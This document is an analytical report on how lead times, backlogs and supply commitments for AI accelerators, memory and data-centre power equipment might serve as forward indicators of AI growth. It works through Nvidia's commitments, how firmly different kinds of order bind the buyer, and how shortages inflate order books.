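# Lead times and order backlogs for AI hardware as forward indicators

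## Lead times, backlogs and the parts of an AI data centre

An AI data centre is a building full of specialised chips and the electrical and cooling equipment that keeps them running. Buyers now order much of this equipment many months before it arrives, and gas turbines about six years before. Suppliers' order books are therefore a partial record of how much computing power buyers think they will need. If the people closest to AI expect to need far more computing power in three years, their orders should show it now, because some of the equipment for a site opening then must already be on order.

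An AI takeoff is a period in which AI speeds up its own development and its capabilities rise much faster than before. It might start inside a few companies, with unreleased models, and leave everyone else little time to react. Benchmarks and product releases track what AI can already do, so a forward indicator, which moves before the event, would be useful to governments and others who have to prepare. Hardware orders can be one only if a takeoff needs more hardware than ordinary growth does and the people who expect a takeoff order it in advance.

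### From wafer to powered building

An accelerator is a chip built for AI computation, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU. Most are made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which builds the circuits on a silicon wafer and cuts it into individual dies. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that all the main accelerator families are moving to one generation of TSMC's process, called N3, in 2026. It projects that AI chips will take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. TSMC has to build more cleanroom space, the filtered factory floor where its machines stand, before it can install more machines. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues expected the shortage of cleanroom space to keep output below demand for two years.

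The dies then go to packaging, which for most leading accelerators means CoWoS, TSMC's process for joining processor dies and memory stacks in one package. Chiam and colleagues described CoWoS as tight but easing, partly because other firms can take on some of the work. *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) still described it as tight in July. There is also a queue for packaging tools. TrendForce (2025) reported that the time from a finished design to mass production and packaging has shrunk from seven quarters to three, so TSMC has to order the tools while the chip they are meant for is still in development.

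The memory in the package comes from other companies, chiefly SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. They make DRAM, the working memory in computers, phones and servers, and stack some of the dies into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor. Chiam and colleagues estimate that HBM takes roughly three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM. Making more HBM therefore leaves less memory for everything else, including the servers themselves, which also need ordinary DRAM. Accuris' *AI data center electronic component supply*, which draws on the vendor's own tracking data, lists memory and fibre-optic parts among the components in shortest supply.

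Server makers mount the finished packages on boards with ordinary processors and networking chips, then assemble the boards into racks, which go into data centres. On NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive Jensen Huang told analysts in August that buyers now have to secure land, power and the building shell, often two or three years ahead.

Transformers lower the grid's high voltage to a level the building can use. Switchgear routes the power and isolates faults, battery units (UPS) cover short interruptions, and large generators cover longer ones. Chillers and air handlers remove the heat. Linesight's *Supply chain*, a construction consultancy's market survey, found that the wait for large generators in the Americas had grown from 60–70 weeks in 2024 to more than 100, while the wait for cooling equipment had barely changed. The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers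 and turbines* reports multi-year queues for transformers and switchgear. Developers who cannot get enough power from the grid buy gas turbines, and some are turning to used ones, according to EconoTimes' *Data Center Developers Seek Used Turbines as Orders Outstrip Capacity*. A new power plant also needs a generator step-up transformer, a large unit that raises the plant's output to grid voltage. This is the slower kind of transformer to get, according to *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026), from the industry newsletter Global Data Center Hub.

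| Step | Rough lead time in 2026 | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Processor wafers (TSMC N3) | No figure in weeks; output short of demand until about early 2028 | Chiam and colleagues |
| CoWoS packaging | No figure in weeks; tight in July | Chen |
| Memory and other chips | About 40 weeks for semiconductors as a whole | Accuris |
| Cooling equipment | About 26 to 40 weeks | Linesight |
| Switchgear and UPS | Low 30s to 40 weeks; some switchgear suppliers full through 2028 | Linesight; The Next Web |
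| Large generators | 100 to 105 weeks | Linesight |
| Large power transformers | 128 weeks on average; three to five years for the largest | The Next Web |
| Generator step-up transformers | 144 weeks on average | Global Data Center Hub |
| Gas turbines | About six years | EconoTimes |
| The building itself | About two years to construct | Global Data Center Hub |

These figures differ in quality. The two transformer averages are more than a year old. They come from a survey that the consultancy Wood Mackenzie ran in the second quarter of 2025, according to 赵's *美国电网设备短缺加剧，变压器交货周期创历史新高*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. Lead times have probably not improved much since then. In November 2026, Seattle DJC's *Short supplies of crucial equipment stymie changes to US electricity grid* reported that a large transformer can take more than three years to arrive.

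The last row of the table is the baseline for the others. A generator ordered on the first day of construction arrives at about the time the builders finish. An average power transformer ordered the same day arrives five or six months after they finish, and a gas turbine four years after. Developers who want to open on time therefore have to order the slow items before they break ground, and often before they know who will use the site.

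Electrical equipment makes up less than 10% of the total cost of a data centre, yet a delay to any one item in the power chain can stop the whole project, as Tom's Hardware points out in *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled*. Linesight puts long-lead equipment at 35 to 40% of capital expenditure, but that figure includes cooling and presumably leaves out the chips. The slowest delivery sets the opening date, so a forecast of how much computing power will be running in 2029 has to take several queues into account. A jump in accelerator orders with no matching orders for power equipment would suggest either that the buyers already have the power or that some of the chips will sit in a warehouse.

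### How to measure a queue

Lead time is the time between placing an order and receiving the goods. Backlog is the orders a supplier has accepted but not yet delivered. Some companies report backlog in money and others in physical units such as gigawatts, and the conversion between the two changes with each generation of chips. On the August call, Nvidia put its revenue from one gigawatt of data centre at about $18 billion for its Hopper chips, $25 billion for Blackwell and $40 billion for Vera Rubin, the newest generation. A $40 billion backlog would therefore represent more than two gigawatts of Hopper systems but one gigawatt of Vera Rubin, although the Vera Rubin gigawatt does far more computing.

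The book-to-bill ratio compares the orders a supplier receives in a period with the goods it ships and bills in that period. The backlog grows when the ratio is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1.

Allocation is a supplier's division of its output among customers who want more than it can make. TSMC is allocating its N3 wafers, and Chiam and colleagues see AI customers getting clear priority over phone makers. They calculate that if TSMC moved a quarter of its 2026 smartphone wafers to accelerators, it could make about 0.7 million more of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, provided that memory and packaging were available. Under allocation, deliveries depend on the supplier's preferences as well as on what customers want, so they are a poor guide to demand.

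One piece of arithmetic ties these terms together:

lead time = backlog / output rate

Suppose a factory has 120 units on order and ships 20 a year. A customer who joins the back of the queue will wait six years. The formula assumes that the factory works through its orders in sequence at a steady pace, and it ignores the time needed to build a unit when there is no queue at all, but it is close enough for most purposes. (In queueing theory the long-run version is known as Little's law.)

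In the formula, lead time rises if the backlog grows or if output falls. Suppose the same factory, at an earlier date, has 60 units on order and a lead time of three years. If customers order another 60 units, the lead time doubles to six years. It also doubles if customers order nothing unusual but a fire halves output to 10 units a year. A news report that "lead times have doubled" would be accurate in both cases, but the doubling is evidence of what buyers expect only in the first.

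Someone who watches only the lead time can also miss a rise in demand. Suppose the factory with 120 units on order expands and ships 40 a year. If its lead time is still six years, its backlog must have grown to 240 units, so demand has doubled. This case is likely to matter over the next few years, because Linesight found more than 80% of suppliers of long-lead equipment investing in new or larger plants.

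The formula also helps check published figures. EconoTimes, citing Wood Mackenzie, reports gas-turbine orders of 110 gigawatts at the end of 2025, manufacturing capacity of 60 to 70 gigawatts, and lead times of six years. If the capacity figure is annual, dividing orders by capacity gives less than two years. The most likely explanation is that the 110 gigawatts are one year's orders rather than the whole backlog. In that case, the ratio of about 1.7 is closer to a book-to-bill ratio, and a six-year backlog would be around 400 gigawatts. Alternatively, factories may ship well below their rated capacity, or the six years may apply only to the most popular models.

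### Why orders might say more than forecasts

It is harder to fake a belief with an order than with a forecast, because an order usually commits money, and buyers in these markets have to place it years before anyone knows whether the forecast was right. Executives can predict anything in a speech without committing any money, and many have reasons to sound optimistic.

In August, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told analysts that customers' forecasts pointed to growth of about 100% in the coming fiscal year, but that supply would allow only about 70%. Customers risk little by forecasting too much, so their forecasts may overstate demand. Nvidia's reported sales can understate it, because in a shortage they measure what the factories can produce and leave out what else customers would have bought. The more informative number may be Nvidia's supply commitments, the amount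 it has promised to pay its own suppliers for future goods and capacity.

Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $95.2 billion in January 2026 (NVIDIA, *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary*) to $390 billion by November (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). The $390 billion is presumably the suppliers' part of the $540 billion that Nvidia had by then promised to suppliers and customers together. Kress said in August that the largest amounts fall in the first three years, and in November that the supply agreements run to the end of the decade.

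Nvidia's $390 billion of commitments look about right for the growth it has already announced, and do not by themselves point to anything faster. For the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion and a gross margin of 74.8%, so the goods it sold cost it about $29 billion. At that pace, the commitments would cover a little over three years of purchases. But Kerravala (2026) noted in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that Nvidia now expects to grow by roughly 75% in fiscal 2028, which is close to calendar 2027. If its purchases keep growing at that rate, the commitments would cover a little under two years. This is a rough calculation, and some of the money may pay for factory capacity rather than parts.

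Power equipment orders indicate demand further ahead than chip orders, but less directly. Deloitte's *Semiconductor industry outlook* treats the next 12 months as fairly solid because of the chip backlog, but warns that 2027 and 2028 could turn out very differently if AI earns less than investors hope or if there isn't enough power. Turbines are ordered much further ahead, but the buyer may know little about AI. Chevron, the oil company, ordered seven large gas turbines roughly two years before it signed the agreement to sell their electricity to Microsoft, according to Global Data Center Hub. That order was early and expensive, as a good signal should be, but at the time it reflected an oil company's view of the demand for power. Transformer orders are even more mixed, because they also come from utilities replacing old equipment and factories switching to electricity.

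So the orders placed furthest ahead tend to come from buyers further from the AI labs. A reader can partly correct for this by checking who placed an order. Two other problems are harder to see from outside. Some buyers can cancel and lose only a small deposit. And in a shortage, customers order more than they need in the hope of getting enough, which is called double ordering. If 40 of the 120 units in the factory's queue are duplicates, the real wait is four years, but the factory will keep quoting six until customers cancel the duplicates.

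## How binding an order is

An order shows what a buyer expects only to the extent that the buyer would lose money by cancelling it. A developer who pays 5% of the price to hold a place in a queue may think the project is quite unlikely to go ahead, while one who must pay the full price even if the project is cancelled presumably thinks it very likely. Press reports tend to call both commitments "orders", and some suppliers count them in a single total.

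To compare promises, work out what the buyer would lose by walking away, as a share of the price:

loss on exit = money already paid + money still owed − refunds and resale value

Suppose a cloud company orders $100 million of equipment. If it has paid a non-refundable deposit of $5 million and owes nothing more, the order is 5% binding. If it has to pay the whole $100 million but could resell the equipment for $60 million, the order is 40% binding. This calculation should use the resale value in a slump, because that is when buyers want to get out of their orders. During a shortage, a place in the queue can be worth more than it cost, so almost any contract looks safe to sign.

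| Promise, from weakest to strongest | What the buyer loses by walking away | Where it appears in public accounts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared forecast | Nothing, except perhaps favour at the next allocation | Nowhere; executives mention it on earnings calls |
| Letter of intent | Usually nothing but reputation | Press releases, sometimes a warning in a filing |
| Slot reservation | The deposit | Supplier's customer deposits |
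| Cancellable purchase order | A fee that grows as delivery approaches | Supplier's backlog, but mostly not its remaining performance obligations |
| Long-term agreement with deposit | The deposit, and any penalty for taking less than agreed | Customer deposits; remaining performance obligations and purchase obligations for the fixed part |
| Take-or-pay contract | The full price, less resale value | Remaining performance obligations; buyer's purchase obligations |
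| Prepaid capacity | Money the supplier already has, plus any balance still owed | Supplier's customer deposits; buyer's prepayments |

Remaining performance obligations are revenue that a supplier has under contract but has not yet earned. US accounting rules exclude orders that the customer can cancel without a substantial penalty, and let companies leave out contracts of a year or less. The figure is therefore usually stricter than the backlog in a press release. Purchase obligations are the buyer's counterpart, binding agreements to buy a set amount on set terms. Companies usually describe them in a note on commitments near the end of the accounts. Customer deposits, which many suppliers list as contract liabilities or deferred revenue, are cash that customers pay before delivery. If a supplier announces a large increase in orders but its deposits barely change, most of the new orders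 are probably near the top of the table.

The customer forecasts that Kress cited in August are the weakest kind of commitment. Letters of intent can look much more binding than they are because they involve large sums. In its quarterly filing for July, NVIDIA (2026) described memorandums of understanding with several large investors to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure, and warned that they "may not lead to definitive agreements". OpenAI's letters of intent for memory are equally weak commitments, at least until binding contracts follow.

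Slot reservations are common for gas turbines, where a deposit holds a place on the production line. Ordinary purchase orders for electronics are often cheap to cancel early on but expensive once the supplier has bought materials. Long-term agreements, such as the ones SK hynix has signed for memory, vary most in how firmly they bind the buyer. Some fix the volume and let the price move. If a contract has no penalty for taking less than the agreed volume, that volume is little more reliable than a forecast backed by a deposit.

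Whether prepaid capacity is a stronger commitment than take-or-pay depends on how much is prepaid. A prepayment is already in the supplier's account, whereas a supplier may have to sue to enforce a take-or-pay contract, and a bankrupt customer will not pay in full. But a buyer who has prepaid 10% and owes nothing else loses less by cancelling than one liable for the whole price.

Many announcements leave it unclear whether the buyer is committed to the purchase. On the August call, Nvidia told analysts that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, would deploy two million more GPUs by the middle of fiscal 2029. Nvidia's estimate for another site, discussed below, implies revenue of $100,000 to $130,000 per GPU, so the AWS deployment could be worth $200 billion or more. If Amazon has signed a binding contract for all of the GPUs, roughly that amount should appear among its purchase obligations. Otherwise,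 the two million figure is better read as a plan.

### Nvidia's supply commitments, quarter by quarter

Nvidia is a good company to practise on because it buys from chip and memory makers, sells to cloud companies and AI labs, and publishes its supply commitments every quarter. These commitments are purchase obligations to its suppliers, and they do not require anyone to buy the finished chips. If customers stopped ordering, Nvidia would still owe much of the money. The same position led Cisco, the network equipment maker, to take a large write-down in 2001.

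The series starts at $50.3 billion in October 2025, according to Nvidia's commentary for that quarter as reproduced by Boardroom Alpha. The April and July figures come from NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*. The October 2026 figure comes from secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the November filing.

| Quarter ending | Supply commitments | Rise in the quarter | Goods received (estimate) | New commitments (estimate) |
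| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | $50.3 billion | | | |
| January 2026 | $95.2 billion | $45 billion | $19 billion | $64 billion |
| April 2026 | $119 billion | $24 billion | $25 billion | $49 billion |
| July 2026 | $279 billion | $160 billion | $30 billion | $190 billion |
| October 2026 | $390 billion | $111 billion | $37 billion | $148 billion |

The rise in each quarter understates what Nvidia signed, because commitments drop out of the total as goods arrive. The last two columns roughly correct for this by adding back an estimate of the goods received, which is the cost of what Nvidia sold plus the growth in its inventory. (The January row assumes a gross margin of about 74%.) On this estimate, Nvidia made about six dollars of new commitments for every dollar of goods it received in the July quarter, and about four in the October quarter. The total was still growing quickly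 in the autumn, but the pace of new commitments had fallen by about a fifth. Nvidia also changed the label from "supply-related commitments" to "supply and capacity", so the earliest figures may not cover the same things as the latest.

Longer contracts probably explain a large part of the July jump in Nvidia's commitments from $119 billion to $279 billion, so the jump doesn't show that expected demand doubled. A company that buys $30 billion of memory a year and orders one year ahead has commitments of $30 billion. If it switches to three-year contracts, it has commitments of $90 billion, even though it expects to use no more memory each year. Nvidia attributed the increase primarily to memory, and *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달"* (정, 2026), a report from the Korean agency Yonhap, attributed it to long-term contracts with Samsung, SK hynix and Micron. Higher memory prices also raise commitments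 without adding any memory.

### What the money buys and when it falls due

Nvidia reports memory, wafers, packaging and reserved capacity on one line, so memory's share has to be estimated. Insider's *NVIDIA reported $115.8 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2027* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the filings, also names long-term memory contracts as the main cause of the rise to $390 billion. If "primarily" means more than half, memory accounts for at least $80 billion of the July rise and $55 billion of the October rise. If memory accounts for all of both rises, the total is $271 billion. Neither estimate includes any memory that Nvidia had already ordered by April. Memory is therefore likely to be between a third and three-quarters of the $390 billion.

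Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* seems to give a more exact figure for memory commitments, but that figure matches the one-quarter rise in all supply commitments. The memory total in July may also have been close to $160 billion, but that would be a coincidence.

Reserved capacity is probably a much smaller part. In its November announcement of supplier agreements, NVIDIA (2026) put its deals with Amkor, a chip-packaging company, at nearly $3 billion, including prepayments. It also described "multibillion-dollar funding" for SPIL, a Taiwanese packaging company, which will add capacity dedicated to Nvidia by mid-2029. Kinsus, which makes the substrates that connect a packaged chip to its circuit board, plans to expand its Nvidia-only capacity by more than 3.5 times, with the addition due in the third quarter of 2028. In October,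 Uko (2026) had counted six such suppliers of substrates, packaging, testing and optical parts in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*. Even with generous guesses for deals without a published price, reserved capacity is unlikely to exceed a few tens of billions of dollars. The rest is wafers, other components and assembly.

Nvidia has paid little of the $279 billion in advance, so most of the commitments are purchase orders and long-term agreements rather than prepaid capacity. At the end of July its balance sheet showed $3.4 billion of prepaid expenses and other current assets, and $15.7 billion of other long-term assets. Even if all of that were prepayments to suppliers, which is very unlikely, it would equal only 7% of the total.

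The due dates are more informative than the total. Of the $279 billion, $92 billion was due in the six months to January 2027, $87 billion in fiscal 2028, $88 billion in fiscal 2029 and only $12 billion after that. Nvidia's results and guidance imply that the goods it sells in those six months will cost it about $66 billion, and it is also building up inventory for Vera Rubin. So the $92 billion looks like fairly ordinary purchasing, perhaps with some prepayment.

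Nvidia's commitments for later years are lower than its own forecasts would require. If revenue grows by 70% in fiscal 2028, as Nvidia forecast in August, and goods cost about 28% of revenue, it will need roughly $200 billion of goods that year. In July it had committed to a little over 40% of that. The further $111 billion in the autumn has presumably filled part of the gap. The commitments are flat across fiscal 2028 and 2029, but this is only weak evidence against Nvidia having been preparing for an explosion in demand, because buyers normally commit to less the further ahead they look.

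Nvidia has taken charges on orders that it could not simply cancel. It took a $4.5 billion charge in early 2025 on the H20, a chip for the Chinese market, after the US government restricted exports, and another $0.4 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027 when demand for the H200 faded. Both charges covered purchase obligations as well as unsold inventory. Nvidia could reduce its loss on some items by reselling them. Ordinary DRAM has many other buyers, although its price would fall in the same slump that made Nvidia want to sell. HBM made for one generation of accelerators would be harder to resell.

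### Reconciling the $530 billion and $540 billion totals

The larger totals in the press add other kinds of obligation to the supply commitments. All the components of the $530 billion are in NVIDIA's July commentary:

| Obligation in July 2026 | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Supply and capacity | $279 billion |
| Cloud services that Nvidia rents for its own research | $29 billion |
| Data centre leases for its own use, not yet begun | $25 billion |
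| Promised equity investments | $25 billion |
| Capital expenditure | $8 billion |
| *Subtotal* | *$366 billion* |
| Agreements to rent capacity from AI clouds | $36 billion |
| Leases that Nvidia expects to pass on to others | $20 billion |
| Guarantees, at their maximum | $108.5 billion |
| **Total** | **$530.5 billion** |

Only about a fifth of the sum in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* consists of guarantees, so the title is wrong about most of it. A guarantee costs Nvidia nothing unless a customer defaults.

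The same article, published the day before Nvidia's November results, reported that supply commitments had risen by almost a quarter of a trillion dollars in a single quarter, and attributed the figure to SemiAnalysis. The actual rise was $160 billion. The most likely explanation is that someone subtracted April's supply commitments of $119 billion from July's $366 billion subtotal, which also includes leases, cloud services and equity. The difference is $247 billion.

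The $540 billion that Shilov reported in November probably excludes guarantees. Without them, the July total was $422 billion, and adding the $111 billion rise in supply commitments gives $533 billion, which is close to Shilov's figure. If so, Nvidia's obligations grew by about $118 billion in the autumn, rather than the $10 billion implied by comparing the two headline totals. The investor Tunguz (2026) gave a higher total for the summer, $581 billion, by including $101 billion of equity in startups and cloud companies. Most of that equity is presumably shares Nvidia already owns, which don't commit it to any payment.

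The supply line is the best of these figures for estimating how much hardware Nvidia expects to sell. The guarantees and AI cloud agreements are more useful for judging whether its customers can pay.

### Whether the buyer can pay

A take-or-pay contract is worth little if the buyer runs out of money. In November 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years and annualized revenue of a little over $20 billion. Both figures have since changed, but the contracts depended on revenue that OpenAI did not yet have. If that revenue doesn't come, OpenAI's suppliers will probably have to renegotiate, whatever the contracts require.

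On its August call, NVIDIA put the cloud industry's backlog at more than $2 trillion. Cloud companies report most of this as remaining performance obligations, so it counts as binding. But the accounting figure does not distinguish commitments by rich customers from commitments by startups that still have to raise the money.

Nvidia wrote in its July filing that AI clouds and model makers, which include many of its customers, lacked the investment-grade financing they needed to grow. It has responded by using its own balance sheet to support them.

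The mildest form of support a supplier can give its customers is more time to pay. Customers owed Nvidia $63 billion at the end of July and were taking an average of 60 days to pay, up from 45 a quarter earlier. By late October they owed $81 billion, which works out to about 64 days. Nvidia attributed the July increase to longer payment terms for certain investment-grade customers, so it is probably not a sign of distress. But Nvidia is now recording revenue further ahead of receiving the cash.

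Nvidia also buys shares in companies that use its chips. It spent $42 billion on equity in the first half of fiscal 2027, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, though not all of it went to customers. In October it put $3 billion into Meta's share offering, and Meta agreed to deploy more Nvidia hardware, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Invests $3 Billion in Meta, Locking In Next-Gen Hardware Demand* (2026). Meta can pay for its own chips, so the investment hardly affects how reliable its order is. A startup might need an investment of that size to pay for its order.

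Nvidia promises smaller cloud providers, often called neoclouds, that it will pay for a minimum amount of the capacity they build with its chips. Fortune (2026) reported that the guarantee satisfies the banks, and that Nvidia takes a share of the provider's rental revenue above the minimum. These agreements are the $36 billion of AI cloud agreements in the table and typically last six years. The provider can stop serving Nvidia and sell the capacity to someone else at a better price. Nvidia's commitment shrinks as others use the capacity, so it pays most when demand is weak.

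The largest item is the guarantee for a campus in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy is building it, and OpenAI will lease about 4.25 gigawatts there for 20 years. If OpenAI defaults, Nvidia has to cover defined parts of the lease and power payments, up to $105 billion. The guarantee takes effect in nine phases, starting in fiscal 2029, and the amount guaranteed in each phase falls as OpenAI pays. The guarantee ends early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. In return, the site will use Nvidia hardware almost exclusively. Nvidia estimates that each generation of equipment there could amount to about 1.5 million GPUs and $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue.

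Critics call such deals circular because some of the money that pays for Nvidia's chips comes from Nvidia or depends on its credit. In the simplest version, Nvidia buys shares in an AI lab, and the lab signs a contract to rent computing power from a neocloud. The neocloud borrows against that contract and Nvidia's minimum payment, then buys Nvidia's chips. Nvidia reports the sale, treats it as a sign of demand and orders more memory. This can continue for some time before anyone outside these companies has to pay for AI. Fortune reported in August that investors disliked the circularity, and Jon Peddie Research (2026), a graphics-industry analyst firm, described Nvidia as increasingly involved in its customers' businesses.

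Kress replied that "independent capital still underwrites every deal on its own merits" and that Nvidia is not making loans. Kress also called the platform "fungible and durable", meaning that other customers could use the equipment if a partner changed its plans. Nvidia's sales figures support its case too, because hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of its $107.6 billion of data centre revenue in the October quarter, and Nvidia expects its large cloud customers to keep securing their own sites.

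The hyperscaler share shows that most of the demand would exist without Nvidia's support. The point about loans is less convincing. A guarantor loses about as much as a lender if the borrower fails, and a bank that lends because Nvidia has promised a minimum payment is partly judging Nvidia's credit rather than the neocloud's. The equipment is fungible only while other customers want it. These risks look separate in the accounts, but a slump in AI demand would probably bring them on together, leaving Nvidia to pay for idle capacity and memory it could not use while defaults triggered its guarantees.

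The orders are still informative, but mostly about the expectations of whoever would bear the loss. The Ohio lease shows that Nvidia is willing to risk up to $105 billion on OpenAI needing that much computing power, and being able to pay for it, into the 2030s and 2040s. It shows less about OpenAI's own confidence than a lease backed by OpenAI's cash would.

Even if every contract in the chain is sound, adding together the figures that different companies report can count one expected customer payment more than once. The same future computing power can appear in a cloud company's backlog as a promise from an AI lab, in Nvidia's sales forecast as a GPU order, and in a memory maker's order book as a long-term agreement.

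### A checklist for any reported order

1. **Who pays?** Find the company that would bear the loss if the project failed. If it is the supplier, through a guarantee, an investment or a minimum payment, treat the order as evidence of the supplier's expectations.
2. **How much?** Separate fixed amounts from maximums, options and hoped-for later phases. Compare the fixed amount with the buyer's revenue and cash.
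3. **When?** Look for a schedule by year. A larger total spread over more years may mean longer contracts and no extra demand.
4. **What happens on cancellation?** Look for deposits, penalties and resale rights. If no terms are public and the sum appears in neither side's accounts, treat it as a letter of intent.

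## How shortages inflate orders, and how to test for it

A buyer with a sound project and good credit may still order more than it needs if it expects the supplier to run short. It may ask one supplier for too much, place the same order with several suppliers, or order earlier because the wait has grown. Any of these can make demand look two or three times as high as it is. Each unwinds differently when the shortage ends, so it helps to know which one is inflating orders.

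### The rationing game

Suppose a factory can make 100 units and two buyers need 80 each. The factory divides its output in proportion to orders, so if both order 80, each gets 50. If one orders 160 instead, it gets 67 units and the other gets 33. The other buyer expects this and also orders 160. Each then gets 50, as before, but the factory now has orders for 320 units when the buyers need only 160.

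If orders cost nothing to place or cancel, the buyers have no reason to stop at 160. To get its full 80 units, a buyer has to order four times as much as its rival, and the rival has the same incentive.

Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, analysed a version in which buyers inflate their orders only up to a point. In their model, identical retailers order once, before anyone knows how much the manufacturer can make. If output falls short of total orders, the manufacturer allocates it in proportion to orders. Otherwise each retailer receives everything it ordered and bears the cost of any surplus. Lee and colleagues prove that in equilibrium, where no retailer can gain by changing only its own order, every retailer orders at least as much as it would if supply were unlimited, and more if demand and output are both uncertain.

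A simple version shows how large the effect can be. Let q be the probability that the factory in the example makes only 100 units, and suppose that otherwise it can fill every order. Each missing unit costs a buyer p, and each surplus unit costs it h. When both buyers order z units, ordering one more raises a buyer's allocation in a shortage by 25/z units. The expected gain equals the expected cost when

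z = 25 × (p / h) × q / (1 − q)

If the formula gives less than 80, each buyer orders the 80 units it needs. Suppose a missing unit costs ten times as much as a surplus one. Each buyer then orders 250 units if the chance of a shortage is 50%, and 80 if it is 20%. Recorded demand can therefore fall from 500 units to 160 because a shortage has become less likely, even though each buyer still needs 80.

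In AI hardware, p is probably high compared with h while a shortage lasts, because a lab that can't get accelerators may fall behind its rivals, while one with too many can rent them out. But h is close to the loss on exit described earlier, so buyers who judge it by today's resale prices will order too much.

The incentive to inflate orders also depends on how the supplier divides its output. The table applies formulas from Liu (2012), *Equilibrium Analysis of Capacity Allocation with Demand Competition*, to the same two buyers and 100 units.

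| Allocation rule | Both order 80 | One orders 160, the other 80 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proportional: everyone gets the same percentage of its order | 50 and 50 | 67 and 33 |
| Linear: everyone's order shrinks by the same number of units | 50 and 50 | 90 and 10 |
| Uniform: equal shares, but nobody gets more than it ordered | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 |

*Capacity Choice and Allocation* (Cachon and Lariviere, 1999) studies rules for dividing a supplier's limited capacity among retailers who know their own needs better than the supplier does. It shows that a broad class of these rules rewards inflated orders, while others lead retailers to order exactly what they need. But no rule of the second kind maximises the retailers' total profit, and switching to one can leave the supplier, and even the retailers, worse off. Suppliers therefore have reasons to keep using rules that distort their order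 books.

Honest ordering under the uniform rule also requires that buyers not compete for the same customers, but cloud companies and AI labs do. In Liu's model, two retailers sell in one market. Suppose they would sell 40 and 20 units if supply were unlimited, and the supplier can make 64. In one worked case with a wholesale price of zero, the smaller retailer raises its profit by 28% by taking half the capacity and selling 32 units, because its rival then has fewer to sell. In the equilibrium Liu gives for such cases, each retailer orders the supplier's entire capacity. Orders would then total 128 units, even though the retailers together wanted 60 and there was no real shortage.

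### Duplicate orders

A buyer that needs 100 units may order 100 from each of three suppliers and plan to keep the first 100 to arrive. The three order books then total 300 units. Each supplier sees a reasonable order from a customer with a real need, so nobody can detect the duplication from one order book alone.

A buyer can place duplicate orders only if suppliers are interchangeable, so duplicates are easier to place for ordinary DRAM than for N3 wafers, which only TSMC makes. But an order book can contain duplicates even if no buyer orders twice. If three developers compete to host the same AI lab and each orders a transformer for its own site, all three order in good faith, but the lab will use only one site. The other two developers may find other tenants, or they may cancel.

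In *The Impact of Duplicate Orders on Demand Estimation and Capacity Investment*, Armony and Plambeck (2005) examined what happens when a manufacturer sells through two distributors and does not know that its orders include duplicates. A customer who finds one distributor out of stock sometimes tries the other, and orders from both if both are out. When one order arrives, the customer cancels the other.

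Suppose 100 customers want one unit each and 40 of them order from both distributors. The manufacturer records 140 orders and later 40 cancellations. It concludes that demand was 140 and that 29% of customers gave up waiting, when demand was 100 and nobody gave up. Armony and Plambeck prove that a manufacturer in this position overestimates both demand and the rate at which customers cancel. It may still build too little capacity at first, but if demand is stable, it builds too much in the long run. They argue that such errors contributed to Cisco's $2.2 billion inventory write-off, which motivated the paper.

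### Lead-time stretch

Order books can also grow without anyone ordering too much. A buyer that needs 10 units a year and faces a one-year lead time keeps 10 on order. If the lead time rises to three years, the buyer has to keep 30 on order to go on receiving 10 a year, and it intends to take and use all 30. If that rise happens within a single year, the supplier receives orders for 30 units from the buyer that year instead of 10.

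The general relationship, for a buyer with steady needs, is

orders placed in a year = annual need × (1 + increase in lead time, in years)

Here that gives 10 × (1 + 2) = 30. Dividing the orders by the term in brackets gives the buyer's actual need. If the lead time then stays at three years, orders fall back to 10 a year. If it drops to one year, the buyer already has three years' worth on order and may order nothing for the next two years. Someone who took the tripling for growth would probably then conclude that demand had collapsed.

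A long queue can also sustain itself. Suppose a factory ships 20 units a year to two such buyers and has 20 on order, a one-year backlog. As a precaution, it starts quoting a lead time of three years. Each buyer orders another 20 units to cover the two extra years, and the backlog rises to 60 units, or three years of shipments. The quoted lead time is now correct, although the buyers need no more than before.

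Part of the increase in orders under a long lead time reflects what buyers expect to need in later years. If the same buyer expects to need 10 units in the first year, 15 in the second and 22.5 in the third, it will have 47.5 on order. Stretch alone would account for 30 of these, the total if demand stayed at 10 a year, and the other 17.5 are evidence of expected growth.

Uncertainty about demand makes the swings larger. Lee and colleagues call the general pattern the bullwhip effect: orders to suppliers vary more than sales to customers, and the variation grows at each step up the supply chain. A retailer that sees a jump in sales expects some of it to last. It orders enough to replace what it sold, plus extra for the higher demand it now expects while it waits for delivery. The longer the wait, the more extra it orders. In their model the result is

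variance of orders / variance of sales = 1 + 2ρ(1 − ρ^(v+1))(1 − ρ^(v+2)) / (1 − ρ)

where v is the lead time in periods and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how much of a change in demand carries over into the next period. If the periods are quarters and ρ is 0.8, orders have about 5.0 times the variance of sales at a one-year lead time and 8.2 times at three years.

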